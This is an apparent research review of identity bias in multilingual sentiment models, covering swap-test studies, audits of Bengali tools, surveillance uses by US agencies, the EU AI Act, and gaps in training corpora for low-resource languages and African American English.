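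The two sentences in each German and Japanese pair also differ in whether they mention origin at all. The pairs compare "that Korean person" with "that person", or "the Turk" with "him", because people seldom mention that someone belongs to the majority. This keeps the sentences natural, but a model might score any sentence that mentions a nationality lower, including the majority's. Gender pairs do not have this problem because they name a gender in both sentences, so measurements of racial and gender bias in these languages are not directly comparable.

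### Pretraining in one language

*Bias Beyond English* uses the translated tests to examine whether pretraining brings prejudice into a sentiment model. In each language, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same Amazon reviews, labelled with one to five stars. One was an encoder pretrained on text in that language, and the other was a simple word-counting classifier that learned only from the labelled reviews.

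With five labels, the gap for a pair can range from −4 to 4. They use 3% of the output scale, or 0.12, as a yardstick, which they admit is arbitrary. An average gap of 0.12 means that the model takes one star off 12 of every 100 sentences about the minority, or moves three of every 100 from the highest score to the lowest. They plot the gaps against this yardstick but do not list their values.

The word-counting classifiers had the largest gender and race gaps in every language. Their errors were also more extreme. The German classifier often changed its prediction from very positive to very negative when the sentence mentioned a minority, while the pretrained German encoder more often changed from neutral to negative. Gender gaps frequently disfavored men.

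This doesn't establish that pretraining text is free of prejudice, because the word-counting classifiers were also far less accurate. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.38 in Japanese to 0.53 in English, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for the encoders. Classifiers this inaccurate are likely to change their predictions when any word changes. English models tended to have the smallest gaps, and English also had the highest F1 for both kinds of model.

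### Pretraining in many languages and labels in English

In the second 2023 study, on cross-lingual transfer, whose training recipe was described earlier, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared three ways of building a model for a language. They covered English as well as the other four languages.

| System | Text for pretraining | Sentiment labels |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | The target language | The target language |
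| Intermediate | Many languages | The target language |
| Cross-lingual | Many languages | English |

The gap between the monolingual and intermediate systems reflects the multilingual encoder, and the gap between the intermediate and cross-lingual systems reflects the English labels. The study is known for its 1,525 models, but most of these are copies saved at intervals during training, and the comparisons use only the finished ones. (The breakdown in the appendix multiplies out to 1,425.)

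Transfer usually raised bias. The next table gives the change from the monolingual to the cross-lingual system.

| Language | Gender bias | Racial or immigrant bias |
|---|---|---|
| English | Rose | Unchanged |
| Japanese | Rose, against men | Unchanged |
| Chinese | Rose a little, with more extreme errors | Not tested |
| German | Fell | Rose |
| Spanish | Fell | Rose |

For gender, Goldfarb-Tarrant's team had predicted this pattern. German and Spanish mark gender on articles and adjectives much more than English, Chinese and Japanese do. An encoder trained on many languages should therefore pick up more information about gender than one trained only on Japanese, and less than one trained only on Spanish. The prediction was right for all five languages. The chance of getting all five directions right by luck is 1 in 32, but the languages also differ in many other ways, so this is modest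 support for the idea.

Racial bias was more common than gender bias and usually larger. In every language and system, the average racial gap was either about zero or against the minority, while gender gaps favored men in some cases and women in others. The mention of nationality may account for some of the racial bias in German and Japanese, but the English and Spanish tests use names for both groups and show bias in the same direction.

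The source of the extra bias varied. German racial bias jumped with the multilingual encoder, which often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible score, and English labels then reduced that bias. In Spanish, the English labels raised the bias against immigrants, and in Chinese they caused most of the change in gender bias.

Compressing the cross-lingual models reduced racial bias but lowered F1 by about one point and increased gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese.

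### Which groups score higher in which language

*Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages* (Levy, John and colleagues, 2023) covered more groups: five races, six religious positions (including atheism), 17 nationalities and two genders. The team wrote 63 templates, ranging from "This summit is a wonderful event to celebrate Jewish women" to "Everyone hates Hispanic men". Humans translated the sentences into Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Hebrew. To deal with grammatical gender, the team gave every person in a sentence an explicit gender, in English too, and analysed the male and female versions separately.

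Levy's team fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R on labels from all five languages and recorded the probability of "positive" for each sentence. The table shows how far each group's probability was from the average over all races or nationalities. Each range covers four results, one for each combination of encoder and gender.

| Language | Nationality tied to the language | Russian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
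| English | American: 0.001 to 0.032 | −0.076 to −0.026 | −0.085 to −0.014 |
| Spanish | Spanish: 0.031 to 0.051 | −0.124 to −0.039 | −0.104 to −0.002 |
| Italian | Italian: 0.057 to 0.118 | −0.088 to −0.040 | −0.102 to −0.014 |
| Chinese | Chinese: 0.006 to 0.078 | −0.047 to −0.010 | −0.150 to −0.088 |
| Hebrew | Israeli: 0.059 to 0.115 | not given | −0.122 to −0.062 |

Levy and colleagues conclude that models favour the groups that dominate each language's culture. The religion result for XLM-R also fits this conclusion, as other religions scored 0.05 to 0.12 below the majority religion in English, Spanish, Italian and Chinese. Levy's team took the majority religion to be the one mentioned most in each language's Wikipedia, which was Christianity for the three European languages and Buddhism for Chinese.

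The models seem to favor rich English-speaking countries in general, in addition to any preference for the home country. "American" and "Canadian" scored above average in English, Spanish, Italian and Chinese. In Spanish, XLM-R scored "Australian" (0.073 for women, 0.056 for men) above "Spanish" (0.036 and 0.051).

The results for race depended heavily on the chosen term. "Black" scored below average in every language, while "African American" scored better than the other groups. Levy's team suggest that the two terms may evoke different perceptions of people. The word "black" also has gloomy meanings unrelated to people, which could lower its score.

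For gender on its own they found no significant difference, but with only 54 sentences they would probably have missed a small one.

### Why the studies disagree about pretraining

Levy's team also tested whether multilingual data increases the differences between groups. They measured the spread, the standard deviation of one template's scores across groups. The figures below average their results over the five languages and both genders.

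| Groups | Labels from one language | Labels from five languages | Pretraining on one language | Pretraining on five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.080 | 0.093 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| Religion | 0.085 | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Nationality | 0.060 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning on five languages raised the spread in 13 of the 15 combinations of language and attribute. Pretraining on five languages raised it in seven, lowered it in seven and left one unchanged.

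This seems to contradict the transfer study, in which multilingual pretraining caused most of the increase, but the two studies made different comparisons. Goldfarb-Tarrant's team compared existing encoders. The multilingual one had more parameters (179 million against 110 million), a vocabulary four times as large, different pretraining text and a fine-tuning learning rate 100 times higher, any of which could affect bias. Levy's team pretrained their own encoders on Wikipedia, with the same number of articles for every language, so they came closer to isolating the effect of adding languages.

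The two studies also fine-tuned on different data. The transfer study replaced local labels with English ones, while Levy's team added labels from four other languages to the local ones. The team's labels came from Amazon reviews in English, Spanish and Chinese, Facebook comments on politicians in Hebrew, and tweets and hotel reviews in Italian. When the team fine-tuned only on Amazon reviews, in the three languages that had them, the scores changed less. Mixing kinds of text may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of mixing languages.

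The measures differ too. In an average gap, errors against one group cancel errors against the other, but in a spread they do not.

*Bias Beyond English* is easier to reconcile with the transfer study, because it compares a pretrained one-language encoder with a model that had no pretraining, while the transfer study compares a multilingual encoder with a one-language one. Pretraining can reduce bias even if moving to a multilingual encoder can increase it. Both the encoder and the source of the labels can change how a model treats identities, and nobody can yet predict the direction of the change for a new language, so developers need to test the finished model.

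### People who belong to two groups

A Black woman may face a bias that is more than the bias against Black people plus the bias against women. Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, looked for this in English, Spanish and Arabic. They made four new versions of the Equity Evaluation Corpus, with Latino and Anglo names in English and Spanish and with Arab and Anglo names in English and Arabic. Their models predicted the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness rather than polarity. They then fitted

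score = β₀ + β₁ × (minority) + β₂ × (woman) + β₃ × (minority and woman)

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if not. β₃ is the extra effect of belonging to both groups.

For anger in English, β₃ was negative for all three encoders. Câmara's team read this as the opposite of the "angry Black woman" stereotype, but β₃ is only the extra effect, and the total effect for Black women is β₁ + β₂ + β₃.

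| Encoder | Black men | White women | Black women | β₃ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | +0.008 | −0.021 | −0.041 | −0.028 |
| mBERT | +0.014 | +0.018 | +0.017 | −0.015 |
| XLM-R | −0.001 | +0.003 | −0.002 | −0.004 |

The first three columns compare each group with white men. With English BERT, sentences about Black women got the lowest anger scores. With mBERT, they got higher scores than sentences about white men and about the same scores as sentences about white women. All of these effects are tiny. If the regression uses log-odds, as this type usually does, even a coefficient of −0.041 changes a score by only about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

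Results also changed with the language. Arab names raised predicted anger by 0.061 with an English encoder but lowered it by 0.026 with an Arabic one, and they raised predicted sadness with both. One possible reason for the difference is that Arab names are ordinary in Arabic text, where a transliterated "Justin" is unusual.

Câmara and colleagues call their results contradictory, and chance probably contributes. They report 300 coefficients and mark those with p-values up to 0.10, a threshold about 30 would meet by chance alone. Some of the models also predicted poorly because the researchers trained only a small network on top of each encoder, without fine-tuning the encoder itself. The XLM-R model's scores for Spanish anger had a correlation of only 0.14 with human ratings. Small coefficients from such a model are weak evidence about its fairness.

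### Short, artificial sentences

Templates give control over every word, but they can produce sentences unlike those in real reviews, such as "I talked to Latoya yesterday", and the result may depend on the particular template. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of earlier bias tests without changing their meaning. Across four language tasks, the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. The Equity Evaluation Corpus is vulnerable to this problem because it has so few templates, and the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also criticises it for covering only two genders.

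Results also vary between training runs. In the transfer study, models that differed only in their random starting point were about equally accurate on reviews but had quite different gaps on the template sentences. Goldfarb-Tarrant's team therefore trained each model five times and took a majority vote. A swap test of a single training run could easily give a different result if the model were retrained.

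### Large language models

The encoders in these experiments date from 2018 and 2019. The closest repeat with newer models is *No LLM is Free From Bias* (Kumar, Urlana and colleagues, 2025), which gave the Equity Evaluation Corpus to four small open-weight LLMs and asked them to rate the intensity of each emotion from 1 to 100. The sentences were all in English. This was one of six bias tests, and every model showed some form of bias across the six.

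In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six LLMs choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, gender affected the choice most, followed by age, the name's popularity and race. The transfer study found racial bias more common than gender bias, while Câmara and colleagues found gender bias the most common. Choosing a name is a different task from scoring a sentence, so the newer result does not settle whether race or gender matters more in sentiment models.

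The one large multilingual experiment swaps politicians, countries and companies instead of ordinary people. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) tested 16 open-weight LLMs in English, Russian and Chinese on sentiment and nine other tasks. An LLM wrote about 1,000 sentences per task, each meant to have one correct label regardless of the name inserted. To check that artificial sentences give realistic results, they repeated the measurement on real news sentences and tweets with the names swapped. For Llama 3 70B in English, individual politicians' scores on artificial and real news sentences correlated at 0.93.

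Across all tasks, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Western countries averaged +0.28 and countries of the Global South −0.05. Unlike Levy's encoders, these LLMs did not favor entities from the language's home country. Chinese entities scored lower in Chinese than in English, and Russian entities scored lower in Russian than in English. Elbouanani and colleagues attribute this to training mostly in English, which is plausible but untested. The difference could also come from the targets, since Levy's templates describe people and these describe states and firms.

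The bias scores are standardized for each sentence by subtracting the average score over all names and dividing by the standard deviation. A model whose probability of "positive" varies between 0.90 and 0.91 from country to country can therefore get the same bias scores as one whose probability varies between 0.50 and 0.90. The scores show how consistently a name ranks above or below others, but not how often it changes a label.

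This affects two of their main findings. Average bias was 0.203 in English, 0.088 in Russian and 0.085 in Chinese, and it was higher in larger models than in smaller ones (0.105 against 0.076). Both differences could simply reflect a steadier ranking of names in English and in larger models. Counting how many labels changed after each swap would show whether that is the case, and a firm could use the same count to see how many of its own texts are at risk.

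## Audits of published tools and records of real use

In the identity-swap experiments, researchers trained many of the models themselves, whereas Das and colleagues tested tools that anyone could download. On 3 November 2022, they searched for Bengali sentiment analysis tools and found two on PyPI and 31 on GitHub. They kept the 13 that worked or came with enough code and data to rebuild.

Seven of the 13 tools are neural networks and the other six are older statistical classifiers. Individual developers or small teams built most of them, using text from social media, blogs, news sites and other online platforms as training data. Das's team found no mention of user testing or checks for identity bias in any of the documentation.

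### Thirteen Bengali tools

The test sentences came from an existing collection of Bengali text on gender, religion and nationality, drawn from Wikipedia, classic literature, Bangladeshi laws, Human Rights Watch and hand-written templates. Most of the sentences come in pairs that differ only in the identity they express. Some pairs name the identity, as with "Bangladeshi" and "Indian" (13,528 pairs), and others imply it through word choice. For example, Hindus usually call an elder sister *didi* and Muslims call her *apa*, and the choice between two words for water suggests the writer's country. The collection has 8,834 implicit pairs for nationality.

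Das and colleagues converted every tool's output to a scale from 0 to 1. They then split the data into ten parts, tested each one, and treated a skew as consistent only if it was significant in at least eight.

| Groups compared | Tools scoring the first group higher | Tools scoring the second group higher | No consistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 5 (38%) | 4 (31%) | 4 (31%) |
| Hindus and Muslims | 4 (31%) | 5 (38%) | 4 (31%) |
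| Bangladeshis and Indians | 10 (77%) | 2 (15%) | 1 (8%) |

No tool was neutral on all three identities. Four were skewed on all three, and the other nine were each neutral on exactly one.

The skewed tools mostly lean the same way only for nationality, where the split is 10 to 2. If each skewed tool were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this lopsided would happen about 4% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because some tools share training data and so are not independent.

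The counts also do not measure how large the skews are. Each tenth of the nationality data has about 2,200 pairs, enough for a test to usually detect an average gap of less than a tenth of the gaps' standard deviation. Das and colleagues chart the scores but do not report each tool's average gap, so some of the "biased" tools might almost never change a label when the nationality changes.

One tool, T1, made its most striking error on "I talked to elder sister yesterday", which it scored at 0.00003 with the Hindu word for sister and at 0.99 with the Muslim word. Over the whole collection, however, T1 gave Muslim sentences lower scores than Hindu ones, so it looks more erratic than consistent in its preference.

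### Disagreement between the tools

Each of the 13 tools gives its own score to a sentence such as "Women don't protest when they are mistreated". For each identity, the average scores differed significantly in all but about three of the 78 possible pairs of tools.

Das and colleagues conclude that an analyst's findings could depend heavily on the choice of tool. That is probably true, but comparing averages is only indirect evidence for it. Two tools could rank every sentence in the same order and still have different averages if one scores everything 0.2 higher. The share of sentences that two tools label with opposite polarities would be more informative, but Das's team did not report it.

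They also found that sentences explicitly naming a nationality scored lower than sentences implying one through vocabulary. But the two groups contained different sentences, so subject matter alone could produce the gap. One sentence that names a nationality is about a 2019 Bangladeshi romantic comedy, while one that implies it is about water freezing below zero. Some of the collection comes from Human Rights Watch, whose reports are likely to mention nationalities while describing abuses.

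### Who built the tools

The developers of seven tools reported their gender, religion and nationality to Das's team. Five tools came from Muslim men in Bangladesh, one from a Hindu man in Bangladesh and one from a mixed-gender Hindu team in India. Chi-square tests showed no significant relation between these backgrounds and the direction of a tool's skew (p = 0.23 for gender, 0.15 for religion and 0.66 for nationality).

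Seven tools are too few to detect a relation between developers' backgrounds and their tools' biases. Even if the Indian team's tool had scored Indians higher and all six Bangladeshi tools had scored Bangladeshis higher, that match would arise by chance one time in seven, because any of the seven tools could have been the one that favored Indians. The result therefore does not show that developers' backgrounds are irrelevant.

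The individual cases do not suggest a simple pattern either. The Indian team's tool scored Bangladeshis higher, and one of the Bangladeshi developers' tools scored Indians higher. Both tools by Hindu developers scored Hindus higher, but of the five by Muslim developers, two scored Muslims higher, one scored Hindus higher and two scored neither higher.

### The argument about colonial hierarchies

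Das and colleagues interpret their results using Dourish and Mainwaring's idea of a "colonial impulse" in computing. On this view, computer systems, like colonial administrations, apply one scheme to everybody, reduce people to a few categories and rank those categories.

Das and colleagues argue that sentiment tools revive old hierarchies in Bengal by scoring some identities above others. They trace these hierarchies to British rule. The British contrasted the "manly Englishman" with the "effeminate Bengali" and hardened the division between Hindus and Muslims. In 1947 they partitioned Bengal by religion. The western part, with its upper-caste Hindu majority, went to India, and the eastern part went to Pakistan and became Bangladesh in 1971. Millions of people fled across the new border. In India, the eastern dialect became associated with refugees and farm labour, and its speakers still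 face contempt.

The scores support the first part of the argument, that no single scheme fits everybody, because tools that measured one objective quantity should agree far more than these do.

Ten of the 13 tools scored Bangladeshis higher, so the scores do not support the claim that the tools reproduce the old ranking, which puts the Bengali of West Bengal above the Bengali of Bangladesh. The tools have no common ranking for gender or religion. The nationality result is also a poor test of attitudes to dialect, because about 60% of the pairs swap the names of the nationalities rather than vocabulary.

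If the harm lies in treating people differently along lines that colonial rule drew, regardless of the direction, then nearly any result would support the argument. With thousands of pairs, a small classifier will probably show a consistent gap for almost any swap of words, including words with no political history. The historical reading would be stronger if the gaps for nationality were much larger than the gaps for control swaps, such as two fruits or two neutral place names.

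Das and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation. Bangladeshis build most Bengali language tools, and the tools may reflect their norms. This fits the direction of the nationality skew, but the researchers did not examine the training data, and their comparison of developers could not test this explanation.

The 13 tools date from 2022 or earlier, but the newer multilingual encoders that Lia and Roy Dipta compared on Bengali and English also disagreed widely with one another. Das's team withheld the tools' names to protect the developers, so others cannot easily repeat the 2022 test on the same tools, and a firm that uses one of them cannot tell which results are for its tool.

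### Content moderation

Das and colleagues chose the 13 tools because they were available, and they did not study who uses them. They are mainly concerned about content moderation. If a website removes posts partly because a tool scores them as negative, a skewed tool could lead it to remove more posts from or about one community.

An earlier study of the Bengali version of Quora, by Das and two others, found that automated moderation of language was probably affecting users, but it could not determine whether sentiment tools played any part. Other research that Das and colleagues cite found that Bangladeshi and Indian Bengalis each suspect moderators of favouring the other group, though these suspicions are not evidence about a model's errors.

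The link between biased scores and biased moderation is therefore inferred, though later work sometimes treats it as a finding. Lia and Roy Dipta write that the Bengali audit found inconsistencies that "undermine moderation accuracy", but Das and colleagues did not test a moderation system. Lia and Roy Dipta also cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which multilingual classifiers moderate content on the scale of a government. This study is closer to real use, although a classifier for harmful content is not necessarily a sentiment model.

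### Border and immigration agencies

Through freedom of information requests, 404 Media obtained documents about ONYX, a social media monitoring tool that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought from the firm Fivecast. A statement of work for CBP dates from May 2023. According to an overview by Fivecast, the software can target individuals, groups, single posts or events. It detects sentiment and emotion, and its charts include "anger" and "disgust". 404 Media reported in 2025 that ONYX also tracks sentiment and emotion over time.

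CBP has also used Babel X, a search tool from Babel Street. According to Vice, the company's website advertises access to information in more than 200 languages and mentions sentiment analysis. This does not show that CBP used the sentiment feature, or that the feature works in all of those languages, since a search tool can collect posts in Tigrinya, for example, without being able to classify their sentiment.

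Outsiders cannot estimate how often these tools misclassify Spanish, Arabic or Bengali text from an overview of functions and a count of languages, because neither is an accuracy test. Scores in independent benchmarks differ between languages, which is a reason to ask for accuracy tests before relying on the tools' output.

The Nation's *Trump’s Border Security May Search Your Social Media by ‘Tone’* describes an earlier trial in which the US immigration service, USCIS, tried a screening platform developed by a defence research agency. USCIS judged it "not a viable option" because the accounts it found did not always belong to the people being screened. Even perfect sentiment scores would not have fixed this, because the scored posts could have been someone else's.

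The newest case concerns Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In December 2026, the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of its plans to monitor social media. Wilkins (2026), in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly*, reports that ICE sought contractors to write daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) reports that the plan covers nine platforms and that ICE hired the firm Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million.

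Flowers (2026), in the podcast summary *ICE's Social Media Surveillance Program and the Database They're Building*, says that the reports sort posts into positive, negative and neutral, the usual labels of a sentiment model. But human analysts can use the same labels, so this does not prove that software sorts the posts.

If a model does the sorting, the more harmful error is labeling a neutral or friendly post negative, which puts its author at risk, whereas in customer service the error that matters is missing a complaint. A model that labels posts in African American English as angry when the dialect's speakers see no anger in them would put more of those speakers' posts in the log. To be even-handed, an agency would have to compare false positive rates for the negative class across languages and dialects.

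### Customers, staff and public opinion

Das and colleagues mention customer service, healthcare, public administration, and tracking opinion on politicians and current events among the uses of sentiment analysis. These general descriptions do not link any named organisation to a language or an error rate.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito as companies that claim their technology reveals employees' emotional and mental states. These products analyse biometric data, meaning measurements of the body or behaviour, so evidence about text models does not apply to them directly, although culture may affect both.

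The Bengali audit suggests that the results of opinion tracking can depend on the choice of tool. Two of the neural networks, T7 and T8, both gave men and Muslims higher scores, but T7 scored Bangladeshis above Indians and T8 did the reverse. Two analysts comparing how a newspaper writes about the two countries, one using T7 and the other T8, could reach opposite conclusions from the same articles without any warning. Unequal recall also distorts any reported total, and maps may make Black neighbourhoods look angrier.

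### Recorded and inferred harm

None of this research identifies a person harmed by a sentiment score. Das and colleagues, Lia and Roy Dipta, and the researchers who studied anger in Los Angeles tweets all measured model outputs but did not trace any output to a decision about a person.

Some people who post online have faced documented consequences, but these have no known link to a sentiment score. 404 Media reported in 2025 that hundreds of students in the US had lost their visas, many for protesting against Israel. MATR's *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE’s plans to surveil social media in real time* (2026) mentions that a content creator received a written warning. In both cases the content of the posts could explain the outcome, whether or not a model was used. To attribute such an outcome to a model's misreading, an investigator would need the post, its score and evidence that an official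 relied on the score.

The lack of a traced case of harm is weak evidence of safety, because people whose posts enter a monitoring system seldom learn their scores, and someone whose complaint a firm never answered cannot tell whether a model misread it. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) warns that data systems for monitoring migrants process potentially inaccurate information and can influence life-changing decisions. Sentiment errors could plausibly cause harm in this way, but how often they do is unknown.

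### Text and the EU AI Act

The European Commission interprets the EU's AI Act as excluding sentiment scoring of written text from emotion recognition. Article 3(39) of the Act defines emotion recognition systems as those that identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) bans inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and does not mention biometric data. However, the Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to biometric data, for consistency with the definition. For example, they say the ban covers inferring emotions from the way a person types but not sentiment analysis of an article's text. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply the same definition to emotion recognition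 outside work and education, which the Act permits but classes as high-risk. Both sets of guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

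A text model can still be high-risk because of its purpose. The draft guidelines say that even a system estimating age and gender could qualify if border authorities use it to assess the risk that foreigners pose. A tool that scored travellers' posts for the same purpose would probably qualify too. Oddly, though, call-centre software that infers a customer's anger from the pitch and volume of their voice is high-risk, while software that infers it from a transcript of the same call does not count as emotion recognition. The Commission is concerned partly because people express emotions differently across cultures, which is also true in writing, as the softened complaints in the Japanese reviews show.

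## How training text shapes errors

A model can learn softened complaints, regional idioms and the friendly use of old insults only from text that contains them. Developers take most of their training text from the web, which has far more writing from some communities than others.

Pretraining adjusts the encoder's vector for a word each time the word appears. XLM-R's pretraining text contained about 3,000 times as much English as Oromo, so a word that appeared 3,000 times in the English text would appear about once in the Oromo text at the same rate of use. One sentence is little evidence of whether a word is praise or an insult, and repeating that sentence during training adds no new evidence.

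Idioms are harder for models because a phrase appears less often in training text than the words in it. For example, the Twi phrase "gyae gyimii" is milder than its separate words, so a model that has rarely seen the whole phrase relies on the harsher meanings of the words. Similarly, when a sentence has several unfamiliar words, a model labels it mostly from the familiar ones.

More training text does not remove such errors entirely. NepBERTa was trained on 0.8 billion words of Nepali and still labelled the bitter Children's Day tweet positive. But Baral and colleagues found that NepBERTa reversed the polarity of only two of the 479 test sentences in all three training runs.

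### The amount of text per language

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi et al., 2020) sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much unlabelled text and labelled data each has. It counts Wikipedia pages to measure unlabelled text, and entries in two large catalogues of language datasets to measure labelled data.

| Class | Resources | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
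|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no text of either kind | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some unlabelled text, almost no labels | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 0.3 billion | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | Plenty of web text, too few labels | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4 | Much unlabelled text, fewer labels than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
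| 5 | Plenty of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The number of speakers does not explain the differences. Joshi et al. compare two official languages. One has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the other has 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. The first has about 225 times as many articles per speaker.

The classes are rough, since a dataset of 300 sentences counts as much as one of a million and Wikipedia is only a proxy for the rest of the web. But *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022), a later analysis with more sources, also found that resources are concentrated in widely spoken languages with institutional backing.

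The imbalance persists in the corpora used to train current models. Azime and colleagues examined FineWeb2, a web corpus from 2025 with more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English. Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents and French 7%, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%.

### Text in the wrong language

Some of the text that web datasets list under small languages is unusable. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers to read up to 100 lines from each of 205 corpora, each the part of a public web dataset assigned to one language or language pair. In 87 of the corpora, less than half of the lines were usable, and in 15 none were.

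The total of 87 bad corpora overstates the problem for encoders, which learn from single-language text. Of the 99 single-language corpora, 20 were bad. The other 67 bad corpora were among the 106 that the team read from three of the five datasets. Those three consist of sentences paired with translations, which developers use to train translation systems. The team also chose the smallest corpora on purpose, so a random sample would have had a smaller share of bad ones. The paired data still matter for sentiment tools that translate a text before scoring it.

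Google pretrained its multilingual model mT5 on mC4, one of the single-language datasets. Much of mC4's "Shona" is Kinyarwanda, and much of its "Hawaiian" is Twi. A developer may therefore list Shona among a model's languages even though the model was trained on very little of it. Latin-script text was especially poor for languages usually written in another script. In one dataset, every line that the volunteers read in ordinary Urdu script was usable, but only 0.5% of the Latin-script Urdu was. This is bad for sentiment analysis because people often write informal messages in Latin script.

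These problems are easy to miss because more than half of the lines in mC4 come from eight large languages with nearly perfect text. The average share of usable lines across languages was 72%, but weighting each language by its size raises it to 93%.

Cleaning a dataset can leave very little text. When Kreutzer's team ran a better language identifier over one dataset, the share of text labeled Oromo that was actually in Oromo rose from 2% to 33%, but only about 1,000 of 22,000 sentences remained.

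### Filters and African American English

English has more text than any other language, but its corpora contain little of some varieties. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) examines C4, an English corpus made from a 2019 snapshot of the web. C4's creators deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine.

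Dodge's team used a statistical model, trained on 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data, to assign each page to a variety of English. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic neighbourhoods, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white neighbourhoods. In a sample of the deleted pages, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, science or law.

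The word list explains only part of the shortage of AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied the same statistical model to 12 corpora used or intended for training language models. AAE made up 0.07% of documents in C4 when the word list was used as a filter and 0.11% when it was not. In the other general corpora, the share ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%. Most of the AAE that people speak or write in private messages never reached the crawl.

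Deas and colleagues compare these shares with US demographics. This comparison exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because AAE speakers may write formal web pages in standard English.

The shares are also uncertain because the statistical model identifies AAE poorly on web pages. Three native speakers of AAE checked a sample of the C4 documents it had identified as AAE. They found AAE features in 45% of the documents it rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAE, but in only 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. Many of the documents without AAE features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages the model classified as AAE, and the rate for real AAE could be higher or lower.

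Even the text that looked genuine was often not typical of everyday AAE. The annotators judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the C4 documents that the statistical model identified shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. A model that learns AAE largely from lyrics and advertising could associate the dialect's grammar with swearing and boasting. That would fit the false anger in the Los Angeles tweets, though Deas and colleagues did not train a model to test this.

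Newer filters score pages for quality, toxicity or language instead of searching for words. Of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested on a recent corpus, 13 were more likely to remove documents in African American English (AAE) than documents in mainstream English. Length or topic may explain some of the difference, since the AAE documents were about a third shorter and the team did not match topics. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because transcripts of natural AAE conversation are scarce online.

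A corpus can also skew a model's scores for a group even when it contains plenty of text about that group. Dodge and colleagues asked a question-answering model pretrained on C4 to choose between two people on questions such as who was a bad driver. The model associated "Jewish" with good answers and "Arab" with bad ones, the kind of association that an identity-swap test detects. The team looked for a possible source in C4 and found that 73.2% of the sentiment-bearing words were positive in paragraphs that mention "Jewish", compared with 65.7% in paragraphs that mention "Arab". This gap matches the direction of the model's bias, but the team say they have not shown that the text caused the bias. The gap also varied by source, from 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles to none in Al Jazeera articles.

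### Text size and accuracy

Models usually score higher in languages with more text. Ojo and colleagues compared LLMs' average scores in 14 African languages with the amount of web text in each. Scores were highest in Swahili, which has over 2.4 GB, and lowest in Wolof, which has 5 MB. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation with the amount of text in FineWeb2 of 0.85 for sorting sentences by topic and 0.64 for translation. With only 14 languages, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.6 to 0.95 for topic sorting and 0.2 to 0.9 for translation.

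These scores are all for tasks other than sentiment, and sentiment scores fit the pattern less well. In the AfriSenti results for AfroXLMR-large, Swahili ranked only ninth of the 12 languages, while the three languages with the most labelled tweets ranked highest. The number of labels may matter more than the amount of web text for a fine-tuned sentiment model.

Several other things vary with the amount of text:

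- **Quality.** Kreutzer and colleagues found that larger corpora were also cleaner. The rank correlation between size and the share of usable lines was 0.66 in mC4.
- **Labelled data and official status.** Of the 517 African languages covered by the collection that Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, assembled, only 45 have more than one dataset. Most of the 45 have official status or are widely spoken in their countries. Adebara and colleagues conclude that language policy shapes model performance, which is plausible, but they ran no test that separates policy from the number of speakers.
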